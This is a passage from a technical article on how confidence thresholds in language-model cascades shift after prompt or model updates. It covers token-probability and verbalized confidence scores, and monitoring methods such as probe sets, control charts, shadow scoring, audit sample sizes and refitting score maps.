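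The marking rule also affects thresholds, because the accepted error rate depends on it. Switching from a lenient text match to an exact one lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% on three of the question sets. An operator who made this switch between two tests would see the accepted error rate change even if the model, prompt and scores stayed the same.

A formula that converts scores to probabilities doesn't carry over between prompts either. Kim and Kang fitted one for each of two prompts with isotonic regression, a flexible method that preserves the order of the scores. They evaluated the formulas with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With their own prompts, the formulas had Brier scores of 0.196 and 0.170. Swapping them raised both scores to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer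 a probability of 0.5.

The effect isn't limited to small models, since it was at least as large in four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in two other cases:

- When both prompts asked for only a short answer, the gap moved by 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC.
- When the models picked a letter from a list of options, the ECE gap moved by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B it moved by 0.15 on one set of questions and 0.34 on the other.

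Most edits to a working template are probably closer to these cases than to the removal of every instruction. The study also didn't tune a threshold and keep it after an edit, so it doesn't show how many decisions would change in practice. Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold with the same prompt the system will use.

Confidence scores also depend on where the answer came from. With the original prompt, answers the model had written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than answers it had written under a different prompt. A threshold fitted to a model's own answers is therefore probably too strict when the model checks answers from elsewhere.

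### Format tokens

Templates often require the model to put its answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, so that other software can read it. If the confidence score is the mean log-probability of the whole reply, that mean includes the formatting tokens as well as the answer.

Suppose a five-token answer has a mean log-probability of −0.40, which gives a score of e⁻⁰·⁴⁰ = 0.67. A new template adds 15 format tokens. The model is nearly certain of them, so their log-probabilities add up to only −0.05. The new mean is

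(5 × −0.40 − 0.05) / 20 = −0.10

and the score is 0.90. The model is no more certain of its answer than before, but a system with a threshold of 0.80 now accepts it. In fact, that threshold now lets through any five-token answer whose own tokens would score 0.41 or more.

Longer answers gain less from the wrapper, so it can also reverse the order of the scores:

| Length of answer | Score without the wrapper | Score with it |
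|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 tokens | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 20 tokens | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The one-token answer was the least certain of the three but now has the highest score. If answers vary in length, no new threshold can correct this change in ranking.

The remedy is to average over only the answer's tokens. Near-certain tokens also have little effect on a minimum or a plain sum, two of the combination rules covered earlier. Kim and Kang did average over only the answer's tokens, so dilution by a wrapper doesn't explain their results. Their scores still included some formatting, because Ministral-3-8B often wrote in bold and 342 of its 3,837 answers kept their asterisks.

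### Clumped scales

Format tokens don't dilute verbalized confidence, but models use very few of the available values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions from three datasets, covering general knowledge, school math and common misconceptions. The models had to follow each answer with a confidence score, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the scores.

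| Model | Commonest value | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
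| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The two models' most common confidence scores overstated their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it wrote 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it wrote 95.

Dai and Wang also tried other scales. The 0 to 20 scale was the best, and gave every model a higher M-ratio (the measure of confidence quality that adjusts for task difficulty) than the 0 to 100 scale did. The 0 to 5 scale was too coarse.

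The gains are modest, and there are reasons to wait for a replication. Dai and Wang compute the M-ratio by splitting the scores at 0.90 or 0.95 of the scale, so the result may depend partly on whether the numbers each model gives most often fall above or below those cutoffs. Some results are also oddly uniform. For example, changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered the M-ratio by exactly 0.02 for all six models.

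Switching to a 0–20 scale changes the template, so the old threshold needs rechecking. If the code still divides by 100, a reply of 19 becomes 0.19 and the system escalates everything. Correct rescaling isn't enough, because models don't adapt well to a new range. When the prompt gave a scale of 60 to 100, the models kept writing numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. If a model wrote 90 on both a 0–100 scale and this one, its score would drop from 0.90 to (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75. When the range was 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside it.

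### Why the threshold jumps

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 250 score 95, 550 score 90 and 200 score 80. There are only four possible results:

| Threshold | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 80 or lower | 1,000 |
| 81 to 90 | 800 |
| 91 to 95 | 250 |
| 96 or higher | 0 |

Moving the threshold from 81 to 90 changes nothing, but moving it from 90 to 91 rejects 550 answers, so an operator can't set a threshold that accepts only half of them.

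Thresholds from 81 to 90 all give the same result today, but some tolerate score shifts better than others. With a threshold of 90, the system rejects the largest group if its scores drop by one point. With a threshold of 85, it makes the same decisions even if every score falls by up to 5 points or rises by up to 4.

The Gemini pair in Burleigh's educational cascade is a real example. The small model gave only three confidence values, which left almost no choice of threshold and helps explain why no threshold brought the system close enough to the large model's accuracy to meet Burleigh's target. At the best threshold, 0.99, the system accepted 87% of decisions, but it would accept none if a new prompt lowered every score by 0.02.

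### The case that stated confidence is stable

Some evidence suggests that rewording a prompt has little effect on stated confidence. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a study of how commercial models use web search, tested whether their stated confidence depended on prompt wording. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave highly consistent scores on 100 randomly chosen questions.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a larger test with 11 models and ten ways of wording the instructions. For each question, they kept the wordings that led to equivalent answers and computed the standard deviation of the confidence scores. Their robustness measure is

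1 − average standard deviation

so a score that never changes gets 1. Verbalized confidence got 0.99 on a set of science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. The sequence likelihood, which is based on token probabilities, got 0.94 and 0.95.

Differences in wording probably explain why this result seems to conflict with the large shifts in token scores that Kim and Kang found. Xia and colleagues made small changes, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question", and every version told the model to be concise. Kim and Kang's largest shift came from adding such an instruction.

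Dai and Wang also tried different prompt wordings with GPT-5.2. Telling the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster barely changed the M-ratio, and reversing the labels at the two ends of the scale lowered it slightly.

### Testing the argument on a threshold

Researchers often measure consistency between two sets of scores by their correlation, which doesn't change when all the scores in one set rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a new prompt wording lowers every score in the example above by 5, to 90, 85 and 75. The correlation between the old and new scores is 1, but with the threshold still at 90, the system accepts 250 answers instead of 800. At the Claude prices used earlier, the cost per thousand queries rises from $3.54 to $8.76.

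Many answers can also cross the threshold even when scores from two prompt wordings are highly correlated. If scores follow a bell curve and the system accepts half of them, a correlation of 0.85 between the two wordings means that about 18% of queries get a different decision, with no change in the average score.

The robustness measure has the same weakness. Suppose nine of ten wordings give identical scores and the tenth lowers every score by 0.05. The standard deviation for each question is then 0.015, so robustness is 0.985, about the level Xia and colleagues found for verbalized confidence. An operator who chose the tenth wording would still lose 550 of the 800 accepted answers in the example.

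High robustness can also mean that a score carries little information, since a model that always writes 95 gets a perfect robustness score of 1. Xia and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much the scores changed when a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question. Verbalized confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07 on this measure, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for sequence likelihood.

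Good evidence therefore suggests that small changes in wording seldom scramble the scores, but neither measure shows whether the scores stay on the same side of a threshold. An operator can check this directly by counting the queries whose scores cross it. In the example, a test on 100 typical queries would show about 55 crossings.

### Changes that do move stated confidence

Larger changes to a request can clearly affect calibration. When Kale gave four models access to web search, they answered more questions correctly but their calibration got worse. Expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

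Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident, but overconfidence can't fully explain the error. GPT-5-mini answered 84.6% of the questions correctly with search, so even if it had stated a confidence of 1.0 every time, the error would have been only 0.154. Many correct answers must therefore have had low confidence scores. Whatever the cause, a threshold tuned without search would be unreliable after an operator turned search on.

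A template can also affect how the model writes its answer, for example by asking for full names instead of abbreviations. To test how an answer's form affects confidence, Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same answer to trivia questions and asked them to rate each one. Where the forms differed, the models' confidence in the standard form was 0.152 higher on average. The models usually wrote the standard form themselves, so an instruction that forces another form might lower the scores of right answers.

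Some prompt edits change the reply format so that software can't read the score. When Kim and Kang replaced their 0.0–1.0 confidence prompt with a 0–100 version, Llama-3-8B left out the "Probability:" label in about three-quarters of its usable replies. The other four models kept the label at least 99% of the time. A system that searches for the label and treats a missing score as low confidence would escalate most of Llama's answers.

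### Rewording the confidence question

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer questions and then rate their answers from 0 to 99. Then they replaced the model's wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how this changed the model's preference for high scores. They defined this preference as the average logit of several high scores minus that of several low ones.

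In the cases the researchers focused on, the preference for high numbers fell sharply, and they traced the fall to individual components of the model. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-3B with three other versions of the confidence question to see whether these components depended on its wording.

| Confidence question | Change in preference | Top ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
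| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components are part of the model, not a product of one prompt. The overlap supports this, but the size of the effect varied by a factor of three between wordings that mean almost the same thing. They tested one small model on one dataset, and the original wording itself gave −8.50 in another of their tests. The figures measure a response to swapped answers, not the confidence scores a threshold would use.

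Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one lowered the preference by 7.71, nearly as much as the 8.50 drop from replacing it with the correct answer. These components therefore seem to respond to whether the model gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether it is true. This fits Kim and Kang's results across 20 combinations, where models stated an average confidence of 0.913 for their right answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones. A threshold has to separate right answers from wrong ones using that average difference of 0.10, and a new wording that lowers every score by 0.05 shifts them by half that amount.

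## Monitoring a threshold in use

Monitoring a threshold means checking whether the model has changed, whether the scores of real queries have shifted, and whether the error rate among accepted answers has risen. Any one of these can happen without the others, and only the error rate requires labels to check.

| Question | Labels needed? | Typical false alarm | Typical missed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
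| Has the model changed? | No | A change that doesn't affect real queries | A fault that affects only some requests |
| Have the scores moved? | No | Harder questions from users, which the threshold handles correctly | Answers that get worse while their scores stay the same |
| Has the accepted error rate risen? | Yes | Chance, especially when the operator checks often | A small rise, or one limited to a single type of query |

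*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause or consequences, so answering the first two questions doesn't answer the third.

### A fixed probe set

The one-token test by Chauvin and colleagues is a cheap way to find out that a model has changed. A probe set, a fixed collection of queries, also shows how the change affects the threshold:

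1. Save a few hundred real queries, including plenty with scores near the threshold.
2. Score them several times while nothing is changing, to learn how many cross the threshold by chance.
3. Score them every day with the same prompt, settings and endpoint as the live system.
4. Record how far the scores moved, how many answers changed and how many crossed the threshold in each direction.
5. Raise an alarm when these numbers exceed their normal range.

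Scoring 300 queries a day costs about 50 cents at Haiku's price in Burleigh's study. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a similar routine, in which the operator runs each item several times and logs the results with the prompt and model versions.

Step 2 determines the smallest change the operator can detect. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a study of panels of language models, measured this noise by comparing two halves of a period without changes. Its drift measure was 0.033 between the halves, 0.036 when a tenth of the data came from after a change, and 0.074 when a fifth did. At a tenth, the change was almost impossible to tell from noise.

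Small probe sets can miss updates. When Li switched the AI judge to another model, a monitor that used 50 probe items and rescored one for every 20 live queries detected the switch in only 7% of runs. With 200 items and one rescored for every 5 live queries, the monitor detected the switch in 83% of runs on one dataset and 100% on the other, typically about 500 queries after it happened.

### The acceptance rate on a control chart

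A control chart plots a daily figure between two limits and raises an alarm when the figure falls outside them. For a normal acceptance rate p and n queries a day, the usual limits are

p ± 3 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a rate of 70% and 1,000 queries a day, the limits are 65.7% and 74.3%. The sharpened scores in the earlier example raised the rate to 80%, which would trigger an alarm on the first day. The fault that affected 16% of requests lowered the rate only to 66.8%, so the daily rate would fall below the lower limit on about one day in five.

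The rate should fall outside these limits by chance about once a year. Real traffic varies more than the formula assumes, for example because people ask different questions at weekends, so operators should also look at several weeks of past rates before setting the limits.

*MOSS* (2026) describes a production monitor for search and recommendation systems that uses moving baselines. Every four hours, it compares the share of results that trigger an alert with the average for the past 7 days, and warns if the share is higher by 15 percentage points or more. It also compares the 7-day average with a 30-day average to catch slower changes. It flags sudden improvements in quality as suspicious, a precaution that would also suit threshold monitoring.

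Moving baselines can hide a slow drift. If the acceptance rate rises by 0.25 points a day, it gains 7.5 points in a month, but the 7-day and 30-day averages differ by less than 3 points. So operators should also compare the current rate with the rate they measured when they tuned the threshold.

An alarm has a tuned threshold too, and it may not suit another model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned alarms for long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One alarm detected a planned change in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another detected the change in 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change.

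### Distances between score histograms

The acceptance rate can stay the same while scores move on both sides of the threshold. To detect this, an operator can compare histograms:

1. Divide the scale into bins, with the threshold at the edge of one. For stated confidence, give each common value its own bin.
2. Calculate the share of scores in each bin for a reference period and for today.
3. Add up the absolute differences and divide by two.

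Suppose the threshold is 0.80:

| Score | Reference | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 30% | 50% |

The acceptance rate is 70% both times, but the distance is (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/2, or 30 percentage points.

A distance measures how large a shift is, while a significance test checks whether chance could explain it. On a busy system, a test alone raises too many alarms because it detects even very small shifts. With 100,000 scores in each sample, a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level flags a distance of about 0.006, which is a change of at most 0.6 percentage points in the acceptance rate.

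### Shadow scoring

In shadow scoring, the old and new versions score the same live traffic, but only the old version's decisions take effect. The operator then sorts the queries by what each version did. Suppose 1,000 queries give these results:

| Result | Queries |
|---|---|
| Both accept, with the same answer | 610 |
| Both accept, with different answers | 40 |
| Only the old version accepts | 50 |
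| Only the new version accepts | 60 |
| Both escalate | 240 |

The acceptance rate rises only from 70% to 71%, although 110 queries get a different decision. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends tracking the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, which is 11% here. It warns that this measure misses changed answers when the outcome stays the same, as with the 40 queries here that both versions accept but answer differently.

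Shadow scoring also reduces the number of answers that need labels. The 610 identical answers contribute the same number of errors to both versions, so the operator can find exactly how the number of accepted errors changed by checking only the 150 queries in the next three rows.

The main drawback of shadow scoring is that it requires running a second model on every query. The operator also needs access to both versions, so it works for planned updates but not for changes a vendor makes without notice.

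### A steady acceptance rate with more errors

Suppose a customer-service system receives 500 billing questions and 500 policy questions a day. An update flattens the scores on billing questions and sharpens them on policy questions:

| Questions | Accepted before | Wrong | Accepted after | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 12 | 330 | 7 |
| Policy | 300 | 23 | 370 | 45 |
| All | 700 | 35 | 700 | 52 |

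The acceptance rate stays at 70%, but the accepted error rate rises from 5.0% to 7.4%. Separate control charts for billing and policy questions would reveal the problem without labels, because acceptance falls from 80% to 66% on billing and rises from 60% to 74% on policy.

Li simulated a similar problem by lowering response quality for one type of request, using responses that a cheap AI judge still rated highly. A monitor that pooled all request types never detected a mild loss of quality, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of responses. Separate monitors for each type could detect it with the same number of checks. Li deliberately chose responses that the cheap judge overrated, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

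### What escalation can't reveal

When a cascade escalates a query, the large model's answer suggests whether the small model was right, but the system gets no such check on the small model's answers that it accepts.

In the earlier example of sharpened scores, suppose 120 of the 300 answers the system used to escalate were wrong. After the update, the system accepts 100 of those 300 answers, including 24 wrong ones, so the large model corrects 96 errors instead of 120. An operator who counts corrections would see an apparent 20% improvement, even though 24 more wrong answers reach users.

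Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a long-studied version in diagnostic medicine called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes an extreme case for AI systems, where scores are almost always above the threshold, so the system accepts nearly everything and gets almost no feedback.

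An operator can estimate the number of errors among accepted answers by auditing a random share of them. If the operator checks 5% of a day's 800 accepted answers and finds 3 errors, each one represents 20, so the estimate is 60 errors. A single day's estimate is very uncertain, but the average over many days is reliable if the sample is random and the checks are correct.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to adjust the threshold continuously. The system audits every answer below the threshold and a random share γ of those above it. The goal is to keep the share of the model's errors that go unaudited close to a target α. With α = 10%, γ = 5% and step size η = 0.01, an error found in a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, while an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

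They prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors the model makes. The result doesn't depend on how the scores behave, so it should survive a model update. But with the settings above, the limit falls to one percentage point only after 12,000 errors.

In one test, GPT-5.4 judged 7,040 responses to harmful requests, and the share of errors that escaped was close to the target. On another set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target. The method assumes that the auditor is always right. In a cascade, the large model would miss some of the errors it shares with the small one, so people should check at least part of the sample.

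### How many answers to check

The number of answers an audit needs depends mainly on how small a rise the operator wants to detect. For an old error rate p₀ and a new one p₁, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For the rise in the sharpened example, from 5% to 7.375% (7.4% when rounded), this gives:

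n = (0.427 + 0.220)² / 0.02375² ≈ 740

At the old rate, 740 answers would contain about 37 errors. The operator should raise an alarm at 49 or more.

| Rise to detect | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 3,930 |
| 5% to 7.4% | 740 |
| 5% to 10% | 185 |

If the system accepts 800 answers a day and the operator audits 5% of them, that is 40 checks a day, and the operator needs about 19 days. By then, the system will have accepted about 450 more errors than it would have at the old threshold's normal error rate.

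The formula also treats the old rate of 5% as exact. If the operator estimated it from 700 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 6.6%. Comparing two estimated rates takes about 1,600 answers from each period. For small samples, exact binomial limits are safer than the formula's approximation. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses them to test claims about both the acceptance rate and the accepted error rate.

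Delayed labels allow more errors before the alarm, even though the number of checks stays the same. If each review takes two weeks, the alarm comes after 33 days and about 800 extra errors. Using only the labels that arrive early can be misleading, because customers may report wrong answers quickly and never confirm right ones. The operator should wait until a day's whole sample has labels before using any of them.

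Testing five equally common types of query separately takes 5 × 740 = 3,700 answers and raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 23%. Limiting each test to a 1% chance of a false alarm brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but requires 1,080 answers per type, or 5,400 in all.

Pooling the types is even worse if the problem affects only one of them. A rise from 5% to 7.4% on one type raises the overall rate to only about 5.5%, and detecting that increase takes about 17,000 answers.

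### A monitor with a false-alarm guarantee

These calculations assume a single test at the end of the audit. Checking the results every day makes a false alarm more likely, because each check can raise one. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a method that allows constant checking. It raises an alarm when the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance. In a cascade, it could work like this:

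1. Measure the accepted error rate on labelled answers from normal operation, and calculate an upper limit U for the true rate.
2. At each step, draw 16 accepted answers at random, and get a correct label for one of them.
3. Have a second model answer the same queries, and treat any disagreement as an apparent error.
4. Estimate the current error rate from the apparent errors, using the labelled answer to correct for the second model's mistakes.
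5. Average the estimates so far, and subtract a margin for chance to get a lower limit L.
6. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

The estimate in step 4 is

η · (apparent rate, unlabelled) + (true rate, labelled) − η · (apparent rate, labelled)

Here η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1 and, over many steps, the second model disagrees with 9% of the unlabelled answers and 10% of the labelled ones, but only 7% of the labelled answers are wrong. The estimated error rate is then 9 + 7 − 10 = 6%. The method sets η using earlier data and lowers it when the second model predicts the true errors poorly.

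If the average error rate never exceeds the permitted level, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, however long it runs. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the queries change or how good the second model is. But the labelled answers must be a random sample of the same traffic, so labels from escalations or complaints can't be used. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much higher than the 5% in the audit calculation.

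Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, using questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The true average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a version using only the labels did so at about step 530, so the second model helped only modestly. In runs without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

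An image-classification test also included a method that used no labels from live traffic. That method never raised an alarm, while the new method raised one about 160 steps after the error rate became too high.

The experiments changed the queries but kept the model fixed. The same mathematics should apply to a model update, since that also changes the error rate at each step, but the paper doesn't test this.

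The method reacts slowly to late changes because it averages over its whole history. Suppose the accepted error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 7.4%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average takes about another 145 days to pass 6%. If the jump comes after 20 days, the average takes only 15 days to pass 6%. Operators should therefore restart the monitor after every known update.

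*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current error rate instead of the average. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the rate is at most 5%. The stake starts at 1. With a bet size of 0.5, each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.975 and each wrong one by 1.475. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can check it after every answer and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

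At an error rate of 7.4%, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 575 checked answers. That assumes the monitor starts when the error rate rises and uses the best bet size, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. The method also needs a correct label at every step.

In tests on images, methods of this kind kept false alarms under control. A simple running average detected problems sooner but raised too many false alarms. Changes that happen late take these methods longer to detect, because earlier correct answers have reduced the stake. Using only recent answers speeds up detection, but Timans and colleagues warn that it can cause more false alarms.

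## Refitting or replacing the threshold after a change

An operator who finds that a threshold is stale has four ways to repair it:

| Repair | What it needs | What it restores | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off | A labelled set scored by the new version | The accepted error rate, if any cut-off can reach it | The set is too small, unlike the live traffic or part of the model's training data |
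| Refitted score map | The same | The meaning of the old threshold | The map has the wrong shape, or is so flexible that it fits noise |
| Matched acceptance rate | Unlabelled queries | The cost | The ranking or the accuracy has changed |
| Online updates | Prompt, correct labels for live answers | The long-run error rate | Labels are late, missing or wrong |

### A new cut-off on a labelled set

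The operator runs the labelled queries through the new version, marks its answers against the stored correct ones and sweeps the cut-off again. The old marks can't be reused because the new version may answer some queries differently.

Refitting the threshold works after any kind of shift, as long as some cut-off still meets the target. If the new version's scores rank its answers less well, the operator has to escalate more of them. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* reports a similar result for prediction sets, where recalibrating after an update restores the coverage guarantee and the model's training error then affects only the size of the sets.

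The labelled queries must stay out of the model's training data, because a model is usually too sure of examples it has trained on. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested this on a small model that makes workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. Score corrections fitted to 400 decisions from the training data left a calibration error of 0.087 on new data, versus 0.024 for corrections fitted to unseen decisions. A team that fine-tunes on all its labelled data therefore has none left for setting the threshold.

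Longer cascades have more thresholds to refit and can fit noise more easily. Bouchard tuned two-model and three-model cascades on up to 1,000 labelled queries. Adding the third model improved accuracy on the tuning data, but on new data the accuracy of two-model and three-model cascades differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on all five benchmarks, and the three-model cascades cost slightly more.

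### A refitted score map

An operator can keep the old threshold by mapping the new scores to a scale on which it still works. Three such maps are common.

With temperature scaling, introduced earlier, the probability of an option with logit zₖ is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Logistic regression converts a single raw value x with two fitted numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Isotonic regression fits a step function g that never decreases. It minimizes

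Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))²

where sᵢ is an answer's score and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

In the earlier example, an update multiplied every logit by 1.5. Dividing the new logits by a temperature of 1.5 restores the original scores, so the 0.80 threshold accepts the original 700 answers again. Fitting a temperature to labels makes the scores as calibrated as possible, but it restores the old scale only if the best-fitting temperature for the original scores was 1. It is safer to use a fitted calibration map from the start, set the threshold on the mapped scores and refit the map for every version.

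Temperature scaling needs the logits or probabilities of all the options, while logistic regression works with any single number, including a stated confidence. Zellinger and Thomson first replace the raw probability p with x = log(1/(1 − p)), because many probabilities cluster just below 1. For example, 0.98 and 0.99 become 3.91 and 4.61. The transformation cut calibration error by 28% on average. A probability of exactly 1 would become infinite, so they give it the largest finite value in the fitting data, which leaves answers tied at 1 still tied.

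Isotonic regression assumes only that confidence never falls as the score rises, which makes it the easiest to overfit. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second is wrong. The fitted function gives the first two a confidence of 0.5, because one of them is right, and the last two 1.0. Any later answer that scores 0.8 or more then gets a confidence of 1.0, based on only two right answers.

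Remapping scores without changing their order can't improve their ranking, so for a single threshold it does no more than a new cut-off would. It is more useful when several systems use the same score. Berlin's conversion table for security detectors sets a score of 0.30 to mean a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.70 to mean 0.01%, so one system can send alerts at 0.30 while another blocks traffic at 0.70. On a card-fraud dataset, the actual false alarm rate at the 1% setting was 1.02%, but that test covered one detector, not a series of releases.

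An operator who adds a calibration map to a running system must also reset the threshold. Nandakishore's model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 77%. With raw scores and a threshold of 0.70, 18.8% of decisions passed, and 0.5% of those were wrong. After isotonic regression, 67.2% passed at the same threshold, and 14.0% of those were wrong.

### A threshold that missed its target with no model change

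Nandakishore had aimed for an accepted error rate of at most 10%, not 14%. Nandakishore preregistered the method before fitting anything, then used 1,000 decisions to fit the score map and the threshold, and another 1,000 to test them. The plan was to choose whichever of six candidate maps best fitted the first 1,000 decisions, which was isotonic regression, and then the lowest threshold that kept the accepted error rate on those decisions at or below 10%.

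That threshold was 0.70. The accepted error rate was 9.2% on the half used for fitting and 14.0% on the other half, although the model, prompt and data source were the same.

The test half wasn't harder than the fitting half. When Nandakishore ranked decisions by raw score and accepted the same share of each half, 14.3% of the accepted decisions were wrong on the fitting half and 12.7% on the test half. With the isotonic scores, the rates were 9.2% and 13.0%. The isotonic map was fitted using the errors in the fitting half, so it moved many of those wrong decisions below the threshold, but it couldn't do the same for decisions that weren't used to fit it.

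It also gave some wrong answers a confidence of 1.0. For example, the model rated the severity of a security incident as 3 when the reference answer was 4. No threshold on this scale can reject such an answer without rejecting every answer.

A second test, on a retrained copy of the model, had a smaller miss, with the error rate going from 8.7% to 10.3%. Another language model supplied the reference answers in both tests, so "wrong" means disagreement with that model. This makes the error rates less informative about practical use, but it doesn't limit the comparison between the two halves.

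Two changes would have brought the error rate in the first test close to its target. Using a single temperature, with the threshold chosen by the same rule, gave error rates of 9.4% on the fitting half and 10.0% on the test half. Requiring the upper 95% confidence limit of the error rate, rather than the rate itself, to be below 10% raised the threshold to 0.80 and gave 10.1% on the test half, but the system then accepted 53% of decisions instead of 67%. Nandakishore worked out both changes after seeing the results, so they still need testing on fresh data.

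An operator should therefore fit the map and the threshold on different data, and leave a margin below the target error rate. The margin can be smaller when there are more labels. Suppose the target is 5% and the system accepts 70% of queries. With 300 labelled queries, it accepts 210, and at most 5 of those (2.4%) can be wrong if the upper confidence limit on the error rate is to stay below 5%. With 1,000 labelled queries, it accepts 700, and about 25 (3.6%) can be wrong.

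### How many labels a refit needs

The general bound in Shihab and colleagues' study applies to any distribution of scores. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the same expression to bound the false alarms from a fitted threshold. The table compares the bound with the ordinary sampling error for a cut-off with a 90% coverage target, both at 95% confidence.

| Labelled examples | General bound (points) | Ordinary sampling error (points) |
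|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The bound is larger because it covers every possible cut-off at once, not just the one an operator uses. That includes cut-offs near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. With 200 examples, sampling error alone would make coverage miss its target by about 1.7 points on average, close to the 1.8 points that Shihab and colleagues measured after refitting a cut-off for each task. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also found a bound of this kind too cautious, and its cut-offs reached their target coverage without the extra margin.

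Unreliable labels increase the number of examples needed. That paper's version of the bound divides by (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), where ε is the noise level of the labels, and uses 4 in place of 2 inside the logarithm. With 200 examples and ε = 10%, the bound grows from 9.6 to 12.8 points.

Zellinger and Thomson fitted logistic maps with about 300 examples. On new questions, the average calibration error ranged from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points across benchmarks. Rejecting answers with a confidence below 1 − q brought the error rate to roughly q or less, so the scores could be used directly to set an approximate threshold. A few hundred labels per task is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a strict error target needs a thousand or more.

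### Matching the old acceptance rate without labels

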